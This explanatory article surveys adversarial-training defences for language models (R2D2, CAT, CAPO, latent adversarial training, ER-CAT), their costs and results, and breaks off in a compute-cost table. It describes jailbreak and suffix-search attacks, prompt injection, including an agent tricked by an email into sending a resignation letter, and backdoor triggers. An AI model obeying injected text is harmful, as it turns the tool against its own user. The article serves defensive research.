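# Why few academic adversarial-training methods for language models reached production

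## What adversarial training is, and what counts as reaching production

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to be harder to fool. An automated search looks for inputs that make the current model fail, and the next training step corrects the model on those inputs. The method comes from image recognition, and from 2024 on, several research groups adapted it to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They reported that it made small models far more resistant to attack. The companies that build the most capable models have documented little use of these published methods.

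### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text, mostly from the internet. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including instructions for making something dangerous. In post-training, developers use supervised and reinforcement learning to turn this model into a product and shape how it answers people.

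*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes two kinds of data that teach refusal. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a suitable refusal, which the model learns to imitate. Preference comparisons pair a harmless and a harmful reply to the same request and mark the harmless one as better. Reinforcement learning, or a simpler loss that stands in for it, then makes replies of the better kind more likely. Developers mix in ordinary helpful conversations because a model that refused every request would be harmless but useless. This training may change the model only superficially. The paper cites a study in which most of the effect was on the first few tokens of the reply, which suggests that an attacker who gets the model past its opening words has bypassed much of the training's effect.

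A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model trained not to insult private individuals might decline to write a rude limerick about a user's neighbour. The user then tells the model that it is playing a bad-tempered pirate in a village comedy, and that the pirate must greet the neighbour in verse. If the model writes the limerick, the jailbreak has worked.

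A prompt injection is text that makes a model disobey its developer or user. It is direct when someone types the text into the chat, and indirect when the text sits in a web page, a file or the output of a tool. In a hypothetical indirect case from CyberScoop, an attacker sends someone an email containing instructions for the AI agent that handles their mail. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office note, it finds the email, obeys it and sends a letter of resignation. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, an indirect injection makes the user the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing. According to the US standards agency, NIST (2025), the attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so text that should count only as data can act as a command.

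### The min-max objective

By 2013 researchers had found that a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues soon proposed training on such altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the mathematical form that most later work uses:

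$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta; x, y)\,\big], \qquad W(\theta; x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $(x,y)$ is an example from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$: an image $x$ and its correct label $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over such examples.
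- $\delta$ is the change that an attacker makes to the image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label.
- $W$ is the worst-case loss on one example, the highest that any allowed change can produce.

The inner maximum in the formula is an attack on the model, a search for the allowed change to an image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the attacked images. In practice the two alternate. The attack step computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it has strayed, and repeats this several times. The training step then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels,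 and the next round of attacks is run against the updated model.

This works only if the attack step finds changes close to the worst ones. Mądry and colleagues had no proof that it does, so they tested it. For individual images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

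The set $\mathcal{S}$ determines what the model becomes robust to. If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, by definition no allowed attack succeeds, but the objective does not measure robustness to any other change. For images, researchers usually let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every change that shifts each pixel by at most a small amount, such as 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Black and white stickers on a road sign, which have fooled sign classifiers in physical tests, fall far outside such a set, so a classifier could score perfectly on the objective and still misread the sign.

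### Why text is harder than images

For a language model, $x$ is a prompt and the loss measures how far the reply departs from a safe one. The perturbation $\delta$ is harder to adapt. In an image, an attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, see whether that helps, and continue in the same direction. Tokens are separate items in a fixed list, so an attacker can't move one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". The attacker can use gradients to find promising swaps, but still has to try them.

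In a suffix attack, an automated search finds a string of tokens that makes the model comply when an attacker adds it to a harmful request. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of possible suffixes as $|\mathcal{V}|^m$, where $m$ is the number of tokens in the suffix and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 and a suffix of 20 tokens give about $10^{90}$. That is too many to enumerate, so practical searches test many candidates and keep the best. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this testing takes a lot of compute inside a training loop.

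*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) compared image and text attacks on a model that accepts both. One attack altered an image and the other searched for 32 tokens of text, with the same objective. The text search used about 12 times as much computation and its text did not have to look inconspicuous, but it still did worse than an image attack with a tight limit on pixel changes. The experimenters noted that better search methods for text might narrow the difference.

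Two more obstacles are unrelated to search. In *Position*, a paper on the state of research into attacks, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that images come with a natural limit on $\mathcal{S}$. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, so the change has to be small. With language models, a harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt, so almost any text belongs in $\mathcal{S}$. They also note that nobody has a formula for harm, so attackers optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply opens with "Sure, I can help you with that". In their judgement, even the image problem, with its small fixed limit, remains largely unsolved.

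The methods that appeared from 2024 on differ mainly in what they allow an attacker to change during training. R2D2 trains on suffixes added to the prompt. CAT and CAPO train on small numerical changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. These changes are called embedding-space attacks, and they have no equivalent in typed text. Latent adversarial training uses changes to the model's internal activations.

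### How researchers score attacks

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, and it has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, count test cases. For a harmful behaviour $y$ and $N$ attack prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, an account of OpenAI's automated attacker, count scenarios instead, and a scenario counts as broken if at least one attack on it works. Take ten scenarios with ten attempts on each, and let one attempt succeed in every scenario. The rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. Smaller choices matter as well: Mazeika and colleagues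 found that the length of the reply that the model generates could shift the rate by up to 30% under the scoring that earlier papers used.

A success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker, like most people who attack a commercial chatbot, can only send prompts and read replies. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and OpenAI lists this among the advantages it hopes to use to find attacks before outsiders do.

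An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. Testing against adaptive attacks matters because a new defence can do well against older attacks simply because they weren't designed to beat it. NIST describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke; in one exercise, researchers got past 13 defences by tailoring attacks to them.

### Three senses of adoption

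"Production" here means a model that a developer offers to customers or the public, as opposed to a research checkpoint. Filters that screen prompts and replies from outside the model are a separate safeguard, which a company can install without changing how it trains the model. Mazeika and colleagues described filtering in 2024 as the most widely used defence in production.

"Adoption" is the slippery word, because a developer can take three things from a paper on adversarial training.

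In the narrowest sense, adopting a method means using its published algorithm, with the particular search, loss function and schedule. A company adopts R2D2 in this sense if it runs R2D2, perhaps with modifications, on a model that it ships.

A developer can also adopt the general idea of training on attacks computed against the current model, however those attacks are found. The Decoder reports that OpenAI continuously trains updated agent models against its best automated attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. This applies the general idea with no sign of R2D2 or CAT, and GPT-Red later extended this approach.

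In the loosest sense, adversarial training means only training on attack data. A developer collects attacks from human testers, other models or real misuse, and adds them to the training set with the right responses. Wallace and colleagues report that models quickly overfit to the patterns in such limited collections and stay vulnerable to adaptive attackers. They still call the practice adversarial training, as do many others, but it doesn't meet the definition at the start of this section because it lacks the inner maximum, meaning that nothing searches for weaknesses in the model as it trains. Mazeika and colleagues mention a method that regenerates its attacks four times during training, which places it between a fixed collection and a continuous search.

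Suppose engineers at a developer called Larkfield read the R2D2 paper and decide against running its algorithm. Instead, they download a few thousand suffixes that other people found against other models, pair them with refusals, and add them to the post-training data for the next release. At this point, only attack data has reached production. A few months later, they build a second model that writes new jailbreaks against each new checkpoint of the first, and they train on the ones that succeed. The general idea of adversarial training has now reached production too, but the R2D2 algorithm has not. Larkfield can truthfully say that it uses adversarial training but not the published method.

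### The puzzle and five explanations

Academic groups reported strong results. Mazeika and colleagues claimed that their method, R2D2, achieved state-of-the-art robustness against the best-known suffix attack. Xhonneux and colleagues reported models that resisted up to 100% of the attacks in some tests, using a small fraction of the computation R2D2 required. Yet the documentation of released frontier models (the most capable of their time) contains little sign of the published algorithms, even though the code was public and the companies developing these models had the most to lose from jailbreaks.

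There are five proposed explanations for why few of these methods appear to have reached production. The simplest is that searching for attacks throughout training may take more computing power and engineering effort than developers are willing to commit. The training may also make the model less useful, causing it to refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. The model may learn to resist the attacks it trained on but not new ones. Researchers may have defended against the wrong attacks, such as strings of gibberish tokens, while real attackers rely on persuasion, long conversations and instructions hidden in documents. Finally, developers may have adopted some or all of the methods without disclosing it.

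## How the published methods work

R2D2, CAT, CAPO and latent adversarial training all apply the min-max objective to training examples with the same three parts: a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ that the attack tries to draw out, and a safe reply $y$, usually a short refusal. $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers $x$ with $y$. The attack makes $\hat{y}$ more probable. The training step then makes $\hat{y}$ less probable and $y$ more probable while the attack is still in place.

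The methods attack the model at different points in its processing. To compare them, suppose the model refuses a 12-token request when a user simply types it. The model is the size of Meta's Llama 2 7B, so it turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes these vectors through 32 layers.

Most of the results below come from 2024 tests of open models with 2 to 8 billion weights against the attacks current at the time, so they don't measure how today's products perform.

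### R2D2: suffixes from a standing pool

Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, alongside HarmBench in February 2024. Its inner attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a suffix search that they had found to be the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. GCG looks for an altered prompt $x'$ that lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}} = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x'),$$

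which means a prompt that makes the harmful reply more probable. In R2D2's settings, each step of the search tries 512 candidate prompts and keeps the best.

A full GCG search took about 20 minutes for one prompt on a 7-billion-weight model, far too long to repeat inside a training loop. Mazeika and colleagues borrowed a remedy from earlier work on fast adversarial training, which is to keep the attacks between training steps and go on improving them. R2D2 holds a pool of 180 test cases, each a prompt paired with the harmful reply it aims at. One iteration runs as follows:

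1. Draw 8 test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run 5 steps of GCG on each of them against the current weights, and put the improved prompts back.
3. Compute an away loss and a toward loss on the 8 improved prompts, and a supervised loss on ordinary conversations.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the sum of these losses.

Every 50 iterations, the algorithm resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. The published run started from the base version of Mistral 7B, a pretrained model without chat training, and lasted 500 iterations, for a total of 4,000 draws from the pool. Each place in the pool came up about 22 times on average and received roughly 110 search steps, shared among the successive prompts that occupied it.

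On an attacked prompt $x'$ the two safety losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x'),$$

where $y$ is one fixed refusal. If the suffix has pushed the probability of the harmful reply up to 0.9, the away loss is 2.3. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 0.01. Training therefore pushes hard against a suffix that works and nearly stops once the harmful reply has become unlikely. The toward loss is there because making one reply improbable leaves open what the model will produce instead. The supervised loss, computed on a dataset of ordinary conversations called UltraChat, guards against a model that refuses everything.

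For the example request, R2D2 keeps the 12 tokens and adds a tail of further tokens, which usually look like gibberish. The first tail has little effect. Each time the request comes up, five more search steps improve the tail, until the harmful reply becomes likely and the away loss jumps. The weight update then pushes the model to refuse the request with that tail attached, and the next time, R2D2 searches for a tail that gets past the updated model. The resulting prompts are all text, so an attacker could type any of them into a chat window.

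In the HarmBench tests, GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been among the hardest open models to attack. Mazeika and colleagues also ran progressively longer searches against the R2D2 model and found that they never reached a low loss, though they did against the same kind of model without R2D2.

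Comparing R2D2 with the Llama 2 models does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the models also differ in pretraining and data. Zephyr 7B is a fairer comparison because it shares R2D2's base model and training code and differs only in being trained without the attacks. Every attack in the benchmark succeeded less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr. However, the improvement was smaller for attacks that do not resemble GCG, so both Llama 2 chat models still had lower average attack success rates than R2D2.

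### CAT and CAPO: shifted embeddings

Before a language model computes anything about a prompt, it looks up an embedding for each token, the vector that represents it. In May 2024 Xhonneux and colleagues proposed letting the attack change those vectors directly. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, the attacked prompt is

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\; E(v_2)+\delta_2,\; \dots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

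The limit $\epsilon$ caps the length of each shift. Xhonneux and colleagues set it relative to the average size of an embedding in the model, at 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B. (For two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3-mini, the paper's main text and appendix give different values.)

To find the shifts, the attack repeats one update ten times:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta^{t})\big).$$

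This is the image attack from the previous section, applied to embeddings instead of pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each number in the embedding moves by the same small amount $\alpha$. The attack shortens any shift that grows longer than $\epsilon$.

For the 12-token request, each update adjusts 49,152 numbers at once, using one forward and one backward pass through the model. Ten updates take little enough compute that the method needs no pool and computes a new attack each time an example comes up.

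The wording of the request does not change. No user could type the attacked prompt, so training on it is useful only if the model also learns to resist prompts made of real words. Xhonneux and colleagues set out to test whether it does.

They built two training algorithms on this attack. CAT (continuous adversarial training) uses a loss with the same three parts as R2D2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

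The first term is the toward loss, which uses "Sorry, I can't do that" as the safe reply to every harmful request. The second is the away loss. In the last term, $x_u$ is an ordinary question from UltraChat and $y_u$ is its answer. The training mix has seven of these question-answer pairs for each harmful request.

Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's away loss, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful reply, but could not find a setting that left the model both robust and useful. They used $\log p$ instead, which has no lower bound. Cutting $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers this loss by as much as cutting it from one to one in a thousand. In early experiments this loss came to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests.

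Their fix was a cut-off for each term. Once a loss falls below its cut-off, the algorithm reduces its slope to a thousandth, which all but removes its influence on the weights. The usual cut-offs were −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss. Read as log probabilities, these values mean that the pressure nearly ends when the harmful reply is less than 0.7% likely, or the refusal more than 61% likely. (The inequality in the paper's formula points the other way, but the appendix describes clamping low values, and only that reading prevents over-optimising.)

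CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) drops the ordinary conversations and uses a preference loss. It trains the model to prefer the safe reply to the harmful one while the attack is running, and it measures progress against a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

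The quantity $h$ compares, on a log scale, the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one in the new model under attack with the same odds in the original model without an attack. With $\beta = 0.25$, the setting used for Gemma, the target for $h$ is 2, so training aims to multiply those odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The loss penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting, so once the model prefers the refusal by the required margin, suppressing harmful text further doesn't lower the loss. Xhonneux and colleagues credit this tie to the original model with preventing the collapse into constant refusal. They leave the frozen original model unattacked because attacking it made training unstable.

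Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they started from models that already had chat training and trained only small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA) instead of all the weights. They tested the resulting models with GCG and two other attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR uses one language model to write a jailbreak and revise it based on the target's reply. The table shows each attack's success rate on 40 harmful behaviours.

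| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
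| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The trained Zephyr model labelled CAPO in the published table is almost certainly CAT, because the text reports the same 10% PAIR result for CAT and describes CAPO runs only on Gemma and Phi-3-mini. On the same behaviours, GCG and AutoDAN never broke the R2D2 model, while PAIR broke it on 60% according to the table and 40% according to the text.

CAT sharply reduced GCG's success rate on every model, so training on embedding attacks did protect against suffix attacks, at least. It was less consistent against PAIR, making no difference on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. The sample was only 40 behaviours, so each one changes the score by 2.5 points, and a score of 0 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. A simple adaptive attack published that year broke the original Phi-3-mini every time but never broke the versions trained with CAT or CAPO.

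To check that the attacks were responsible for the gains, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same preference training without them. GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, falling on Gemma and rising on Phi-3-mini. On Gemma, training with one large attack step worked about as well as training with ten. They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and proposed embedding attacks as a proxy that takes less compute. The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models.

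The protection also holds only within the limit $\epsilon$ used in training. When the embeddings could move without that limit, the attack drove its loss to zero on all the trained models checked. Only a white-box attacker can run this attack.

### Latent adversarial training: altered activations

An embedding is a token's starting vector. Each layer of the network reads the vectors and adds something to them, and the running total, called the residual stream, holds what the model has computed so far. In July 2024, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues moved the attack from the embeddings to the residual stream in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

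Latent adversarial training treats the model as a function $f_\theta$ that turns the prompt into activations at some layer, followed by a function $g_\theta$ that turns those activations into a reply. The attack adds a change $\delta$ of limited length to the activations, so the reply comes from $g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)$. In the jailbreak experiments, the attack targeted layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own limit, because attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one. The attack alters only the positions that belong to the request, because the attacker and the model optimise for different replies, and a change fitted to the positions of one reply would not carry over to the other.

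Methods that perturb a model's internal activations are based on a hypothesis about how models store what they learn. Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning mostly suppresses a harmful capability without removing it. Activations in the middle of the network represent a prompt more abstractly than its tokens do, so training against changes to them might remove the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour, whatever wording triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it, and they did not examine the mechanism itself.

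Earlier versions of latent adversarial training were untargeted: the attack only made the correct reply less likely. The 2024 method is targeted, meaning that the attack steers the model toward a specific harmful reply. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log p\big(\hat{y} \mid f_\theta(x)+\delta\big) - \log\Big(1 - p\big(y \mid f_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big),$$

and the model then minimises the same expression with $y$ and $\hat{y}$ exchanged. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations without any attack, protects normal behaviour. For Llama 2 this was supervised training on UltraChat. For Llama 3 it was a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions, which the researchers found generally worked better.

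Other models generated the training triples. Mistral 7B wrote the harmful requests, Zephyr 7B wrote harmful replies, and Llama 2 7B Chat wrote the refusals, so the model being trained learned from many different refusals instead of one fixed sentence.

In the example, the 12 tokens again stay the same. The attack adds a small vector at each of the 12 positions in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, so it can adjust 196,608 numbers in all. These vectors push the model into a state where it would start to comply, and training makes it more likely to refuse from that state. In their main experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this method with ordinary refusal training and an embedding attack like the one in CAT.

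They tested the models against six kinds of input. Direct requests involve no attack. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-guided search for token strings. Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with examples of compliance, here with a GCG suffix added. PAIR and GCG work as described above. The figures are percentages for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over three training runs for the modified models.

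| Training | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Refusal training, embedding and latent attacks | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Much of the improvement came from refusal training alone, which uses no attacks, although the PAIR attack worked better against the refusal-trained model than against the original. The last row adds embedding attacks and latent attacks together, so the table can't show how much the latent attacks contributed.

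The Llama 2 experiments tested embedding attacks separately, but they give only limited evidence of what latent attacks add. Refusal training with embedding attacks had already cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little room for improvement. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness of the methods they tried on Llama 2, although R2D2 had the lowest GCG success rate, at 0.7%. The evidence for steering the attack toward a target is clearer. On Llama 3, the untargeted version gave comparable or slightly worse protection against most attacks and much worse protection against GCG and prefilling.

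The choice of grader affects all of these figures. Sheshadri and colleagues counted successes with StrongReject, a grader based on GPT-4o designed to avoid marking failed attacks as successes. When they judged the same attacks with HarmBench's classifier, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 rose from 8.9% to 54.0%, and GCG's from 19.7% to 59.6%. The ranking of the training methods stayed much the same. After reading samples, they estimated that even with StrongReject, most of the counted successes were false in some cases.

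The best evidence for the latent attack by itself comes from work on backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers took five models into which others had trained such triggers, and tried to remove the harmful behaviour without knowing the trigger. They then scored the models' replies to prompts containing it, giving safer replies higher scores. On one model, standard preference training raised the score only from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. The latent version succeeded on all five models and lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Because the two methods differ only in the latent attacks, and ordinary training could not have covered the trigger by chance, the result supports the idea that internal attacks can stand in for inputs that nobody has found. Removing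 a planted trigger is still a simpler problem than defending against a determined person who invents new jailbreaks.

### ER-CAT: a 2026 revision

MixAT, a 2025 successor to CAT, trains on jailbreak prompts and shifted embeddings together. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, April 2026) examines why learning to resist embeddings that no typed text can produce should also help a model resist typed attacks, a question the original CAT results left open.

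Their answer is a theorem about a much simpler model. It receives $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem in its prompt and has to predict the answer to one more. During training, an attacker shifts the embeddings of the examples by at most $\epsilon$. At test time a different attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves by at most $\rho$, in imitation of a suffix attack. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under the second attack is at most

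$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. Because $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, a stronger embedding attack during training lowers the upper bound on the damage an input attack can do, provided the singular values stay fixed. Training may change them too. Since the result is only an upper bound for a linear model on a regression task, it helps explain CAT's success but not why a given chat model refuses a given jailbreak.

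The formula also suggests an improvement. The bound is smaller when the large singular values are not too large and the small ones not too small. ER-CAT (embedding-regularised CAT) therefore adds to the CAT loss a penalty on the spread of the singular values around their mean $\bar{\sigma}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}(\alpha) + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2,$$

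where $\alpha$ is the weight of the adversarial part of the CAT loss. For the example request, the attack is the same as in CAT. What changes is the table from which the model looks up its 12 embeddings.

Fu and Wang compared CAT and ER-CAT on six models, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts with each jailbreak prompt. They measured usefulness by win rate, the share of ordinary questions on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to an older reference model's. All results are percentages.

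| Model | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | PAIR: CAT | PAIR: ER-CAT | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
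| Gemma 2B | 18.0 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but no model in the table improved on both. Their conclusion is fair for Llama 2, where attacks succeeded much less often and the win rate hardly changed. Vicuna became far more useful but also easier to break, with PAIR's success rate doubling. Llama 3.1's win rate fell by 16 points, while the success rates of GCG and PAIR fell by only about one point. BEAST, another suffix attack, succeeded more often against it, at 9.0% compared with 4.4%.

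It is also hard to attribute the gains to the new penalty, because the CAT runs gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 and the ER-CAT runs gave it 0.1. A lower weight on safety training alone would tend to make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened to Vicuna and Mistral. Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models and were surprised to find that it made little difference. They suggested that the optimiser's rescaling had cancelled the effect. Running plain CAT with a weight of 0.1 would separate the effects of the two changes.

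Fu and Wang's 2026 CAT results also provide a check on the 2024 figures from Xhonneux and colleagues. On Llama 2, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 42.5% to 5% in the 2024 runs, but only from 41.0% to 23.6% in the 2026 runs. On Mistral, CAT did better in the 2026 runs, reducing PAIR's success rate to 12.2%, compared with 77.5% in 2024. The two groups used different versions of Mistral, applied LoRA to different parts of the network, and set different cut-offs, with Fu and Wang choosing looser ones to preserve usefulness. The differences in success rate between the two groups' CAT runs are larger than most of the gaps between the methods.

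## The view that training costs too much

The simplest explanation is that adversarial training takes too much computation. Before R2D2 or CAT existed, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set out to adversarially train a 7-billion-weight model, but the attack used to generate training examples was too slow. Image researchers can find a usable attack with one to five gradient computations. A suffix search needs thousands of model evaluations, and a single attack string could take hours, even on several GPUs. Jain and colleagues estimated that text attacks need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks, and called training on suffixes made by an optimiser "computationally infeasible".

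"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" tested a very loose form of adversarial training that takes less compute than the full method. One in five training examples was a harmful request that people had written for an earlier red-teaming project, paired with a refusal. After this training, the suffix attack still worked on about 95% of test requests. When the model was also trained away from harmful replies, it repeated the same token for almost every prompt.

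Other defences looked more efficient. Optimised suffixes are mostly gibberish, so a filter for improbable text caught nearly all of them, though it also flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. Having another model paraphrase each prompt cut the attack's success rate on one 7-billion-weight model from 79% to 5%, but lowered answer quality by around 10%. A developer reading these results in 2023 had little reason to add a suffix search to its training loop.

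### The bill for R2D2

R2D2 draws 4,000 test cases from its pool over a full run. At the 20 minutes that Mazeika and colleagues measured for one GCG attack on an A100, a data-centre GPU, building every one of them from scratch would take

$$4{,}000 \times 20 \text{ minutes} \approx 1{,}333 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

The actual run took 16 hours on 8 A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, so the standing pool of attacks appears to have reduced the compute needed about tenfold.

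That comparison is rough. The 1,333 hours would produce much stronger attacks, because the attack that Jain and colleagues ran searched for 500 steps, while R2D2 searches for only 5 steps per draw. But the 128 hours include the weight updates and the training on ordinary conversations, while the 1,333 cover only the attacks. The 20-minute figure isn't fixed either. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how much compute attacks need, 10 steps of GCG on each of 200 behaviours took 3 to 10 GPU-hours per model, or one to three minutes per behaviour. A PAIR run took at most about one GPU-hour.

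If an A100 costs $2 an hour, the attacks from scratch cost about $2,700 and R2D2 about $260, and a large company could easily afford either. Costs would be much higher at a larger scale. A model with 100 times as many weights needs roughly 100 times the arithmetic for each pass, and because 4,000 prompts are a tiny sample of what users type, a developer might also train on 100 times as many attacked prompts. Together, these changes would multiply the cost by about 10,000, to about $27 million for attacks from scratch and $2.6 million for R2D2, and the developer would pay it again for each new model. Communication between GPUs would add to the cost. At those prices, not using R2D2 in early 2024 was a defensible decision.

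### What cheaper attacks did to the bill

In the same scenario, CAT would cost about $14,000. Xhonneux and colleagues compared the methods by counting passes. A pass is a single run of the model, either forwards to compute its output or backwards to compute gradients.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to compute one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
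| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per weight update, one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

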